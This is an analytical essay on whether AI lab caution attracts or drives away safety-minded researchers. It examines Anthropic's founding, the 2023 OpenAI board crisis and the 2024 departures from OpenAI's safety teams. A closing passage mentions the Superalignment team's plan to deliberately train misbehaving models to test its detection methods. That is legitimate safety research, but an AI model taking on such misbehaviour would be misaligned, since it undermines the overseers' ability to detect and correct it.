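# Do safety-minded researchers move toward cautious AI labs or away from them?

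## The claim, the opposing claim, and what would count as evidence

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, build the most capable AI models and hire from the same small pool of researchers. Some of those researchers think advanced AI could do enormous harm. A researcher counts as safety-minded here if their stated reasons or field of work show that these risks affect where they choose to work.

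People who argue over whether to slow AI development disagree about what researchers would do if one lab held back. Some predict talent flight, in which the lab loses its researchers to rivals because it slowed down. Others predict that restraint would attract and retain researchers. If talent flight is strong, a chief executive who fears the technology still has a reason not to slow down alone. If it is weak, or if restraint attracts researchers, one of the standard arguments for keeping pace is unconvincing.

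Most of the cases come from four companies. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and aims to build artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), progress OpenAI announced around the September release of its GPT-6 Astra model contributed to a debate inside the company over how fast the race can safely go. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), observers have traditionally seen Anthropic as more publicly cautious than other frontier labs, which makes it the obvious test case.

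Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has a newer "superintelligence" operation under Alexandr Wang. Meta spent heavily to staff it but quickly lost several of the recruits, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

### How slowing down could cost a lab its researchers

The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours (2026) makes a current version of the talent-flight argument. It argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over "more customers, more investors, and the best researchers".

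*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post written after OpenAI's staff threatened to leave over Altman's firing in November 2023, describes how a pause could lead researchers to leave a lab. Its author claimed no inside knowledge of lab governance, so the post is reasoning rather than reporting. It considers a unilateral pause, in which one lab halts some of its AI development while its rivals continue. The pause stops the work of capabilities researchers, who make the systems more powerful. Some must change projects, and some may have little to do. They also tend to have the highest status in the company, which would help them persuade colleagues to leave with them, and they know things about training large models that would speed up a competitor.

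In a long pause, researchers at the paused lab stand to lose the work itself, among other things. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier and Chandar, 2026) points out that researchers at OpenAI use models months ahead of anything the public can see. They would gradually lose that advantage as other labs caught up.

The remaining factor is money. Labs pay partly in shares or rights to future profits, and a commenter under the forum post observed that this part of pay would fall steeply in value if the company stopped capabilities work. That risk matters more now because OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to list on the stock market within a year, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (September 2026). Axios's report on the talent wars found that some researchers also worry their skills will command a premium only until AI systems take over more of the work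 of building AI. Researchers who believe this would expect to lose a lot of money by spending a year away from that work.

Rivals that have not paused then make offers to the lab's staff, and they can promise the most advanced work and shares that are still rising. The lab loses people, its models fall behind, and its influence over the rest of the industry shrinks as a result. 80,000 Hours gave a reason to expect the gap to widen. Today a month's pause gives competitors about a month, but a rival whose AI could do all of the research might gain several months in the same time.

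The forum post's author also argued that a lab will avoid pausing if it expects a pause to drive away its best capabilities staff. This makes the argument hard to test, because the threat of resignations can prevent a pause without anyone resigning, which leaves no departures to study.

People inside the labs tend to state only the last step of the argument. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks from its models, and dropped a commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the company's reasoning that if Anthropic slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time*, in remarks quoted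 by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments had stopped making sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the statement blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the inability of any one lab to slow down alone.

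None of these statements is specifically about researchers. A lab that lost customers or investors would also lose its position. So the statements support the claim that slowing down alone puts a lab at a disadvantage, but they don't show that researchers leaving is the cause.

The forum post and its comments also suggest that a lab could warn staff early, give everyone a second role for a pause, offer paid time off (for years, if necessary), and pay in money that keeps its value instead of in shares. If such measures work, talent flight depends a good deal on how well a lab prepares. One sceptic replied that paying researchers to pause their work reduces the supply of talent only until new people learn the trade.

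### How restraint could bring researchers in

The opposing argument is that someone who fears what AI could do may prefer an employer that handles it with care, and may accept less pay or prestige to work there. Economists call this loss of pay a compensating differential. If enough good researchers feel this way, a cautious lab can hire for less and choose from more candidates.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has built this claim into the company's strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that responsible practices "would inspire the best talent" and push other companies to match them. He says many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for a particular responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned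 down what that practice was, and he says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in it.

Amodei has a lot at stake in this claim, and he heard it from people who had just accepted a job with him. Anthropic has also asked applicants how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026). One applicant admitted that they would not be happy, and wrote afterwards that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching. Under those conditions, an applicant's stated devotion to safety is weak evidence about motive, and turning down real money is much better evidence. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*, Burleigh (2025) reported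 that Amodei also said many of his staff had turned down Meta, although Anthropic would not match its offers.

Amodei concedes that the race to the top works less powerfully for a company that is not in the lead, and Anthropic would lose its lead in a long pause. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His recruits joined a careful company that was still developing AI, and he does not offer them as evidence about a company that had stopped.

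### Reputation, restraint and halts

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating different kinds of caution. A reputation for caution is what job candidates and outsiders believe about a lab. It can rest on published research, speeches or promises, and a promise demands little of a lab until it has to be kept. Anyone who joined Anthropic because of its old pledge to pause was responding to reputation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether the company benefited from people who acted on promises it later abandoned.

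Restraint, in the strict sense, means that a lab gives something up for safety or ethical reasons. Axios named two possible examples in its piece on the interviews. Anthropic refused a deal that would have given the US military unfettered use of its technology, and lost government contracts as a result. It also limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattack and defence. Yet Axios doubted that either choice reduced revenue overall, since the Claude app reached first place in the US app store charts after the quarrel with the military. So a researcher who joined in the following months may have been drawn by the refusal or by the company's success.

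A halt interrupts the training of new models, which is the work capabilities researchers came to do. The halts of 2026 were short. OpenAI suspended its largest training run for a few weeks, and Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks.

The talent-flight argument is mainly about long halts, while nearly all the examples in the recruiting argument involve reputation or modest restraint. Both could be right. Even if a hundred researchers joined a lab because of its reputation, that would not show that any of them would stay through a year without a new model.

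### Headcount and composition

A lab's total headcount can also rise while its capabilities team shrinks. For example, an invented lab has 300 capabilities researchers, who train new models, and 50 safety researchers, who work to make AI systems behave as intended, test them for danger and limit the harm they can do. The lab slows down, and over the next year 40 capabilities researchers leave and 60 safety researchers arrive. Headcount has risen from 350 to 370, which looks like evidence in favor of restraint, but the capabilities team has lost more than an eighth of its members. Whether the lab is better or worse off depends on whether it needs to stay at the frontier to have any influence, and the two sides disagree about that.

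A lab's mix of safety and capabilities staff can change without anyone being hired or leaving. During its delay, Anthropic decided to move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Dozens of technical staff had already moved, most of them from the teams that train and run its models. It is unclear from Mathur's report how those people felt about the change, and staff counts can't distinguish a capabilities researcher who now believes in safety work from one who is waiting for a chance to do something else.

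### Other reasons to change jobs

Every move could also have an explanation unrelated to caution, most obviously pay. Amodei's claim about refused offers suggests that his staff accept less than they could get, but The Next Web reported that Anthropic pays the highest salaries in the industry. Both can be true if Meta made its offers to a few stars while Anthropic paid well across the board. Even so, an ordinary engineer's decision to join the company that pays best is not evidence of conscience.

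Share value is harder to rule out as a motive, because it rises and falls with a lab's success. Axios found that some researchers want equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before a stock market listing, and that Amodei has worried about people coming for the money. Anthropic's co-founders have committed to giving away 80% of their wealth and its employees have pledged billions of dollars, according to Fortune (2026), but people who plan to donate their shares still have reason to want them to be worth a lot. A pause would test this explanation, because only then might loyalty to the mission strongly conflict with the value of the shares.

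Researchers are also drawn to labs by the quality of the models and the means to build better ones. They told Axios that they care about computing power, influence over what gets built, and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. A cautious lab that has the best model will attract people for that reason alone. To separate the effect of caution from that of model quality, one would look at who joins a cautious lab that has fallen behind, or a leading lab with a reputation for recklessness.

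Leaving over distrust of a lab's leaders is easy to mistake for leaving over its lack of caution. A researcher may leave because a chief executive broke a promise or pushed out a colleague, and would have left a more cautious lab for the same reason. The researcher's statements on leaving help distinguish the two motives, especially if the person complained about a safety decision rather than a manager.

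Company size distorts the statistics that people quote most. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reported on data from the venture capital firm SignalFire that showed Anthropic drawing engineers from its rivals. One of SignalFire's measures compares arrivals with departures. According to OODA Loop, the firm cautioned against expecting established companies to grow as fast as young ones. Suppose two companies each lose 10% of their staff in a year. One has 1,000 people and hires 500; the other has 10,000 and hires 1,000. The first has five arrivals for every departure and the second has one, even though their employees are equally likely to leave.

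### Where a dissatisfied researcher can go

Where researchers go after resigning is better evidence than the resignation itself. If a researcher accepts lower pay or less prestige to join a more cautious lab, that supports the recruiting argument. A move to a less cautious lab supports talent flight only if the old lab had slowed down and the slowdown contributed to the researcher's decision to move.

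Researchers can also leave the labs entirely. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher announced that he was leaving, in part to write poetry, as Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in an issue about insiders alarmed by the technology. Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September after four months. He left before any of his equity had vested and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. In a departure like his, the lab loses a researcher without a rival gaining one. It also suggests that a reputation for caution can attract people who are then dissatisfied with the lab's conduct.

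Many safety-minded researchers stay at their labs and complain. The Irish Times reported that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta discussed Coxon's warnings in private chats and at dinners, and that some urged their executives to pause until proper safeguards exist. This weakens the assumption that a halt would enrage staff. But the 1,200 signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for government help with a slowdown coordinated among all the leading labs, under which a researcher's lab would lose no ground and no rival would have better work to offer. Their signatures are little evidence of how long they would stay if only their own employer paused.

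## How OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic

At the end of 2020, a group of senior employees left OpenAI together and started a competitor, Anthropic. If concern about safety can make researchers change employers, the effect should be visible here.

OpenAI introduced GPT-3, then the most powerful language model, in May 2020. Soon afterwards it launched its first commercial product, a service that let outside developers use its models. On 29 December OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He had helped to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, and had set the company's research direction with Ilya Sutskever. Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a new project, which OpenAI expected to do more research and less product development.

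Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and Anthropic's president, said in a Stanford interview published by McDowell (2026) that seven people left first and others followed shortly afterwards. Readers of *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, used announcements and LinkedIn profiles to identify ten people who had left, the last of them in February 2021. They also listed an eleventh person, who had left for an unrelated project.

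The seven came from different parts of the company. Daniela Amodei had been vice-president of safety and policy, according to Fortune (2025). Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish had worked on the research behind GPT-3, and Jack Clark had run policy. Chris Olah studied what happens inside neural networks. One of his projects at OpenAI looked for patterns of neurons that a person could interpret, and another found neurons that responded to the same idea, such as Spider-Man, whether it appeared in a photograph, a drawing or text (Fortune, 2026). Daniela Amodei said all seven had done some combination of capabilities, safety and policy work.

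According to later accounts from within the field, none of the seven members of OpenAI's main alignment team, which tried to make AI systems do what people intend, moved to Anthropic. The blog Astral Codex Ten therefore seems to have overstated the departures when it reported at the time that most of OpenAI's top alignment researchers had left, in an item that survives on a page called *Chris Olah*. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, left at about the same time but founded a nonprofit. Some of OpenAI's safety-minded staff thus started a rival, some stayed, and at least one stopped working for a frontier lab.

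Personal ties made the move easier. Unlike a researcher who resigns alone, those who left with the group kept familiar managers and colleagues. Daniela Amodei said that she and her brother had managed all the other co-founders at OpenAI, and she had known two of them for about 15 years. Two others had been roommates.

By June 2021 Anthropic had already raised $124 million, according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021). This was 6.5 times the average for a Series A, which is usually a start-up's first large round of investment.

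### Why the founders say they left

The parting was friendly in public. Amodei told OpenAI's staff that both sides wanted safe artificial general intelligence, and Altman said he looked forward to working with the new group for years. The Astral Codex Ten item called the reasons for the departures "poorly-understood". Two people familiar with the split told the *Financial Times* in May 2021 that it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Matuschak quotes the passage in *Anthropic AI*.

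Dario Amodei's explanation has become blunter. In a July 2023 interview, which appears in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said that the group held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues. One was that language models would keep improving as developers trained them with more computing power. The other was that more computing power would not give the models good values, so someone also had to work on safety. He said the people who held both beliefs trusted each other and wanted to work together. He did not mention distrust of anyone at OpenAI, but by June 2026 he did. Business Today (2026) reports that he asked in a Bloomberg interview why anyone would argue with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

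Daniela Amodei told a Stanford audience that the founders were "running towards something" and wanted a company that put safety and responsibility first. She said it was easier to create one than to pursue that vision inside OpenAI.

The founders sound less eager in a filmed conversation that Anthropic released. One said that nobody had wanted to found a company, but they felt it was their duty. Another said they could not keep doing what they were doing at OpenAI. One co-founder had not wanted to leave, doubted that more AI labs would be good for the world, and argued for a long time that the group should set up a nonprofit and do only safety research. Trust in the Amodeis helped settle the matter. So at least one founder helped build a frontier lab despite starting out close to the view that safety-minded people shouldn't build another one.

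Fortune reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it emphasized commercial products too much and safety too little. Most of them were not against commerce itself, though. Daniela Amodei said they expected Anthropic to be a commercial company, and they made it a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a wider mission. The dispute seems to have been about who would decide how and when to sell the technology.

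In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao writes that Anthropic's founders fundamentally disagreed with Altman and other OpenAI executives about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. In her account, Amodei objected to Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal and to his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear. Amodei saw this as more than ordinary corporate manoeuvring because he thought humanity's fate might depend on the people in charge of AI.

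The Decoder, which summarises reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, gives more weight to personal conflict. In this account, Amodei disagreed early on with Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder. The two sides later fought over control of the language-model projects and recognition, and Amodei repeatedly felt sidelined.

Hao and Hagey could both be right, since someone who fears a technology has more reason to care who controls it. But if Hagey's version is more accurate, an equally worried group on good terms with its managers might have stayed, and the case would be weaker evidence that researchers leave labs over a lack of caution. The founders' accounts of their motives don't settle this, because they come from people running a company that investors recently valued at $965 billion and that, in Hao's telling, built its reputation on the contrast with OpenAI.

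### Builders before and after the move

Some critics in the AI-safety community think the founders' work had made the danger more urgent. Anthropic confirmed the facts behind this charge in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), where it wrote that several members of its founding team worked out scaling laws for AI in 2019. These patterns let researchers predict how much a model will improve as they make it larger and train it on more data. Partly because of those results, the same team led the effort to train GPT-3.

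In the filmed conversation, the co-founders said they had regarded the scaling research as safety work. The safety team that Dario Amodei had started at OpenAI did the research because its members thought forecasts of AI progress would persuade others to take safety seriously. They also wanted to use human feedback to teach models how to behave, which required more capable models than existed at the time. Hao reports that scaling laws, code generation and learning from human feedback all began as safety projects and together brought OpenAI commercial success, and that many people in the safety community came to believe Altman had co-opted their work.

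The critics put more of the responsibility on the researchers. They argue that the team published its methods, that GPT-3 showed other companies what large models could do, and that the founders then added another competitor to the race. One defence is that someone else would soon have built such models. The critics reply that Google, which invented the underlying technique, did not fully commit until ChatGPT appeared. How much the founders sped up the race depends on what other companies would have done without them, which is very hard to establish.

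When Anthropic launched, it said in a statement that Matuschak quotes that it wanted to make research advances that would let it build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". About a year later, in the spring of 2022, it trained the first version of Claude.

In a 2023 essay, Anthropic defended working with large models. It argued that many of the most serious dangers might arise only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It concluded that useful safety research needs an institution that has large models and prioritizes safety. The company admitted that such research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but it thought too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

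In a long pause, capabilities researchers would have a reason to leave, and so would safety researchers who agree with Anthropic's essay, because they also need access to the newest models. A pause of a few months would matter little, since they would still have plenty to study in the existing models. After a year or two, they might have a safety reason to move to a lab that had kept developing new ones.

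### The chatbot Anthropic held back in 2022

Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 but chose not to release it, Dario Amodei said on Nikhil Kamath's podcast, according to NDTV. He said the company feared that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had set off the race.

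Anthropic wrote in March 2023, long before Amodei described the decision on the podcast, that it had trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research rather than release it to the public. This supports the basic facts of his account, though his reasons differ slightly from those the company gave in 2023. The company stressed safety research and a general wish not to speed up AI progress, and said it had begun to release Claude once the gap between the model and publicly available ones had narrowed. The two explanations are compatible, but both come from Anthropic, which benefits from a reputation for restraint.

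Amodei called the delay in releasing Claude "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. NDTV quotes no figure from him, and Claude might not have caught on as ChatGPT did even if it had come first, so the loss could be anything from modest to enormous. Amodei thinks the delay probably gained the world a few months.

Neither account mentions anyone who resigned over the decision or joined because of it. Anthropic was growing in this period, but Hao attributes this to the rapid growth of the AI-safety community in 2021 and 2022. Funding for AI-safety research passed $100 million in each of those years, after averaging less than half as much over the previous seven. The new members "swelled Anthropic's ranks", Hao writes, and also restocked OpenAI's safety teams. Most of them probably didn't know about the unreleased chatbot.

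Hao reports that online forums on AI safety encouraged people to work at the major labs, especially those that seemed to need more watchdogs, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. This complicates both sides of the talent argument, since some safety-minded researchers may have chosen a lab because they thought it was not careful enough. A reputation for caution would not have attracted them, and they might have seen less reason to work at a lab that had already slowed down.

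The delay was also easy for Anthropic's staff to accept. Safety researchers had a strong model to study, and capabilities researchers could keep improving it. The company gave up publicity and customers for a while, but nobody had to stop their work, as some would have if the company had halted training.

The founders did consider something closer to a halt. In the filmed conversation, one of them recalled talking to Christiano in late 2022 about a cap on scaling that would last until researchers solved certain safety problems. They moved on to a series of thresholds, with tests and stronger safeguards at each one, which became the Responsible Scaling Policy. A co-founder also argued that Anthropic could not lead a race to the top by refusing to build the technology. Concern about safety helped move a group of senior people out of OpenAI at once, but the company they went to planned to keep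 building AI, and they might not have joined it otherwise.

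## November 2023: OpenAI's staff threaten to leave for Microsoft

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft. No other case comes as close to the mass departure predicted by people who think researchers will leave a lab that slows down. But the staff were reacting to Altman's dismissal as chief executive, not to a request to slow down.

### From Friday to Tuesday

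A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive. On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors voted to remove Altman. One was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, worked elsewhere and held no shares in the company. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he then quit.

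Over the weekend employees and investors pressed the board to change its mind. On Sunday night the board instead appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, promised the same day to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone else from OpenAI who wanted to join a new research subsidiary, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had worried about employees leaving en masse, according to Courthouse News.

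The staff responded within hours. The Information (2023) reported Microsoft's offer at 12:17 on Monday morning, Pacific time, and the employees' threat to quit at 6:49. In their *Letter to the OpenAI Board*, employees wrote that they might resign and join the subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees". They would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned and the board appointed two new independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They complained that the board had given no written evidence for its allegations, and wrote that it had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

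An early copy of the *Letter to the OpenAI Board* has 505 names, and a later one has 667. The Irish Times reported that 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed by the end of Monday. The more familiar figure of 95% may come from an earlier count, such as the "at least 725" in Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that every signature came from an OpenAI employee.

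Other companies besides Microsoft wanted to hire OpenAI's staff. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, asked OpenAI's researchers for their CVs and offered to match their salaries. One investor said rivals were "crawling all over" the staff.

The board held out at first and was ready to test whether employees would really quit, but late on Tuesday 21 November it agreed to bring Altman back. By then Sutskever had signed the letter. He testified in 2026 that he had reversed his position because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

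### Whether safety was behind the dismissal

The revolt would be a fairly direct test of talent flight if the board had removed Altman to slow OpenAI down, but OpenAI denied that motive from the start. According to Fortune (2023), it told employees over the weekend that the dismissal had nothing to do with its "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and followed a breakdown in communications between Altman and the board. Shear said he had the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex-CEO of OpenAI* (2023).

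After Altman's return, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI, which had an interest in closing the matter, published only a summary of the findings. According to the summary, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. The firm found that the directors who dismissed Altman had expected this to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. It concluded that they had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

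Testimony and reporting since then suggest that safety was part of the board's dispute with Altman. In a report for the other directors, Sutskever had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's reporting, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go before OpenAI's deployment safety board, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

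Toner gave a broader explanation in court, where she said there was no single cause and described a "pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). She had earlier said that Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that was more favorable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's (Fortune, 2024). Some complaints had little to do with AI. The Daily Beast's *Senior OpenAI Leaders Claimed Sam Altman Was ‘Psychologically Abusive’ Before Ouster* cited a *Washington Post* report that several senior employees had complained to the board about how Altman treated people.

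These accounts are compatible. Directors who are supposed to oversee safety can lose trust in a chief executive partly because of what he tells them about safety reviews, without wanting the company to build models more slowly. The board did not halt any training runs or withdraw any products. Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that it did discuss merging with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, which Toner called "an option worth considering". The merger might have produced a more careful company, but Anthropic was also training frontier models.

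### The share sale

The staff had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock market, so employees depended on occasional offers from investors to cash them in. In November 2023 a group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other shareholders, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If the 770 employees had sold $1 billion of stock in equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million. Some would have received much less, since former employees and outside investors could also sell.

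Altman's dismissal put the share sale in doubt almost immediately. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that by Saturday three former employees who had planned to take part expected either no sale or a lower valuation. On Monday, Fortune (2023) noted that the investors had not yet wired the money and called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. After he returned, The Information reported that the sale was going ahead at the same valuation and should close the following month.

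So employees had a financial incentive to get Altman back, and moving to Microsoft was a poor substitute. *OpenAI employees really, really did not want to go work for Microsoft*, Best of AI's summary of a *Business Insider* report, put typical equity packages at $2 million over four years, on top of base salaries usually starting at $300,000. Microsoft had verbally agreed to match OpenAI's pay, but some employees doubted that it would. An employee who didn't intend to join Microsoft could still sign the letter to protect the value of their shares.

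### Bluff and pressure

Wccftech's *OpenAI Employees Did Not Want to Work for Microsoft*, which draws on the same *Business Insider* report, reports that a former employee later described the threat to join Microsoft as a bluff and that others said they had felt pressure to sign. These accounts are anonymous and second-hand, and they don't show how many of the 747 felt the same way.

Outsiders in a LessWrong thread, *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, suggested how pressure to sign might have built up. The signatures were public, so anyone who held out risked being known as one of the few who didn't want Altman back. Each new signature also made it more likely that OpenAI would collapse and its shares would become worthless, while Microsoft's offer stayed open to everyone. Past a certain point, even an employee who thought the letter was a mistake would have had reason to sign it. The commenters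 were guessing. The jump from 505 names to 747 in about a day fits their account, but it also fits sincere anger among employees who learned of the letter at different times.

At least one safety researcher signed because she did not want to work for Microsoft. Rosie Campbell, whose job was to help prepare for superhuman AI, told the jury in 2026 that she feared OpenAI's staff would end up at Microsoft if Altman stayed away, and that Microsoft would be even less committed to safety. She thought his return was the best way to keep OpenAI together, according to a trial report reposted by Sarkariforms. Another employee, who posts online as Roon, took nearly the opposite view, praising the "benevolence of Microsoft" and deploring "the total destructive power of a nonprofit board armed with good intentions" in a post quoted by Reason (2023).

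Signing the letter did not commit anyone to trusting Altman. Steven Adler, Gretchen Krueger and Todor Markov, who had all worked on safety, signed it. In April 2025 they were among twelve former employees who asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and one of the twelve called Altman a "person of low integrity" (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*).

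### The people who did not sign

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* named four people who appear not to have signed, all known for their concern about AI safety. Jan Leike co-led the Superalignment team with Sutskever. The team worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, and Leopold Aschenbrenner was one of its researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and Cullen O'Keefe on policy. All four had left OpenAI by May 2024.

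None of their names is on the copy of the letter with 667 signatures. This is weak evidence by itself, because about 80 people signed later and Campbell's name is also missing from that copy. But Aschenbrenner liked a social media post pointing out that the four names were missing, which suggests that he, at least, didn't think the post was wrong. Leike also called on the board to resign, so he agreed with one of the letter's main demands even if he would not threaten to join Microsoft.

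If Transformer is right, safety staff were heavily overrepresented among those who did not sign. Only 23 employees had not signed by Monday night, and these four would make up about a sixth of them. Transformer also listed eight safety-minded people who left OpenAI in the months after the revolt. Half of them apparently did not sign, compared with 3% of the whole company. This comparison exaggerates the difference between safety staff and other employees, however, because people who later left were probably unhappier than the safety staff who stayed. Three others on the list, Sutskever and the alignment researchers Ryan Lowe and Pavel Izmailov, did sign.

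Most safety staff therefore seem to have joined the revolt, some of them for safety reasons, while a small group stayed out. This is too little evidence to show that safety-minded researchers would stay at a lab that slowed down, but it suggests that they respond differently from their colleagues when a lab's future conflicts with its mission.

### From a dismissal to a slowdown

OpenAI's staff threatened to move within days because Microsoft had offered to hire all of them. This matters for any lab considering a pause. The employees didn't have to find jobs individually or convince a rival to hire them, and they could expect to keep their colleagues. The threat also achieved its purpose before anyone had to leave, and the forum post on employee incentives describes the same effect for a pause.

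Microsoft was an unusually convenient destination, though, because the staff could have resumed much the same work there. It had an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology and had built the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models. An ordinary competitor has no right to use a paused lab's models and might not want hundreds of the lab's employees at once. It could still hire the 20 or 30 people who mattered most, but the 2023 episode offers little guidance about how they would choose, since the staff threatened to leave as a group.

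Loyalty to their leaders would also affect staff differently if those leaders had chosen the pause. In November 2023 the first names on the letter were those of Murati and other senior executives, and Altman was waiting at Microsoft, so employees who wanted to follow their leaders had to oppose the board. If Altman had announced a six-month halt himself and explained why, the same loyalty would have been a reason to stay. A halt that a board imposed on unwilling executives would be much more like 2023, especially if the directors again gave the staff no evidence for their decision.

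Some differences make a pause look riskier. Most of the staff threatened to leave over a change of leadership, even though the board had not interrupted anyone's research. In a long pause, reinstating one popular executive would not give capabilities researchers back their normal work or the value of their shares. The employees had also objected to the idea that the mission could justify destroying the company. Staff at a lab that fell far behind its rivals during a pause would be asked to accept a milder version of that idea.

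## The 2024 departures from OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI's employees never had to carry out their threat to leave for Microsoft, but many of the company's safety researchers left over the following year, mostly one at a time. Their resignations bear on the recruiting argument because they show where safety-minded researchers go when they lose confidence in a lab. They don't test talent flight, because OpenAI had not slowed down.

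### The Superalignment team

OpenAI created Sutskever and Leike's Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to find a way to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company warned that such systems could cause human extinction and admitted that it did not know how to control them. Existing methods relied on human supervision, and people could not reliably supervise systems far more intelligent than themselves. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use vast computing power to have it work on the rest of the problem. To check their methods, the researchers would also train some models to misbehave and see whether their tests detected the misbehavior.

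Leike said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment researchers had joined the team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" and, in the same announcement, invited machine-learning experts who had never worked on safety to apply.

The team also helped OpenAI keep its researchers. Leike later told *The New Yorker* that it was "a pretty effective retention tool" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*). The magazine estimated that the promised computing power could have been worth more than a billion dollars. It also reported that OpenAI's leaders had earlier discussed making countries compete to fund the company, but worried about losing staff and dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he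 was never serious about it. If the magazine's account is right, employees with ethical objections had some power over OpenAI well before 2023, and a promise of resources for safety was one way to keep such people.

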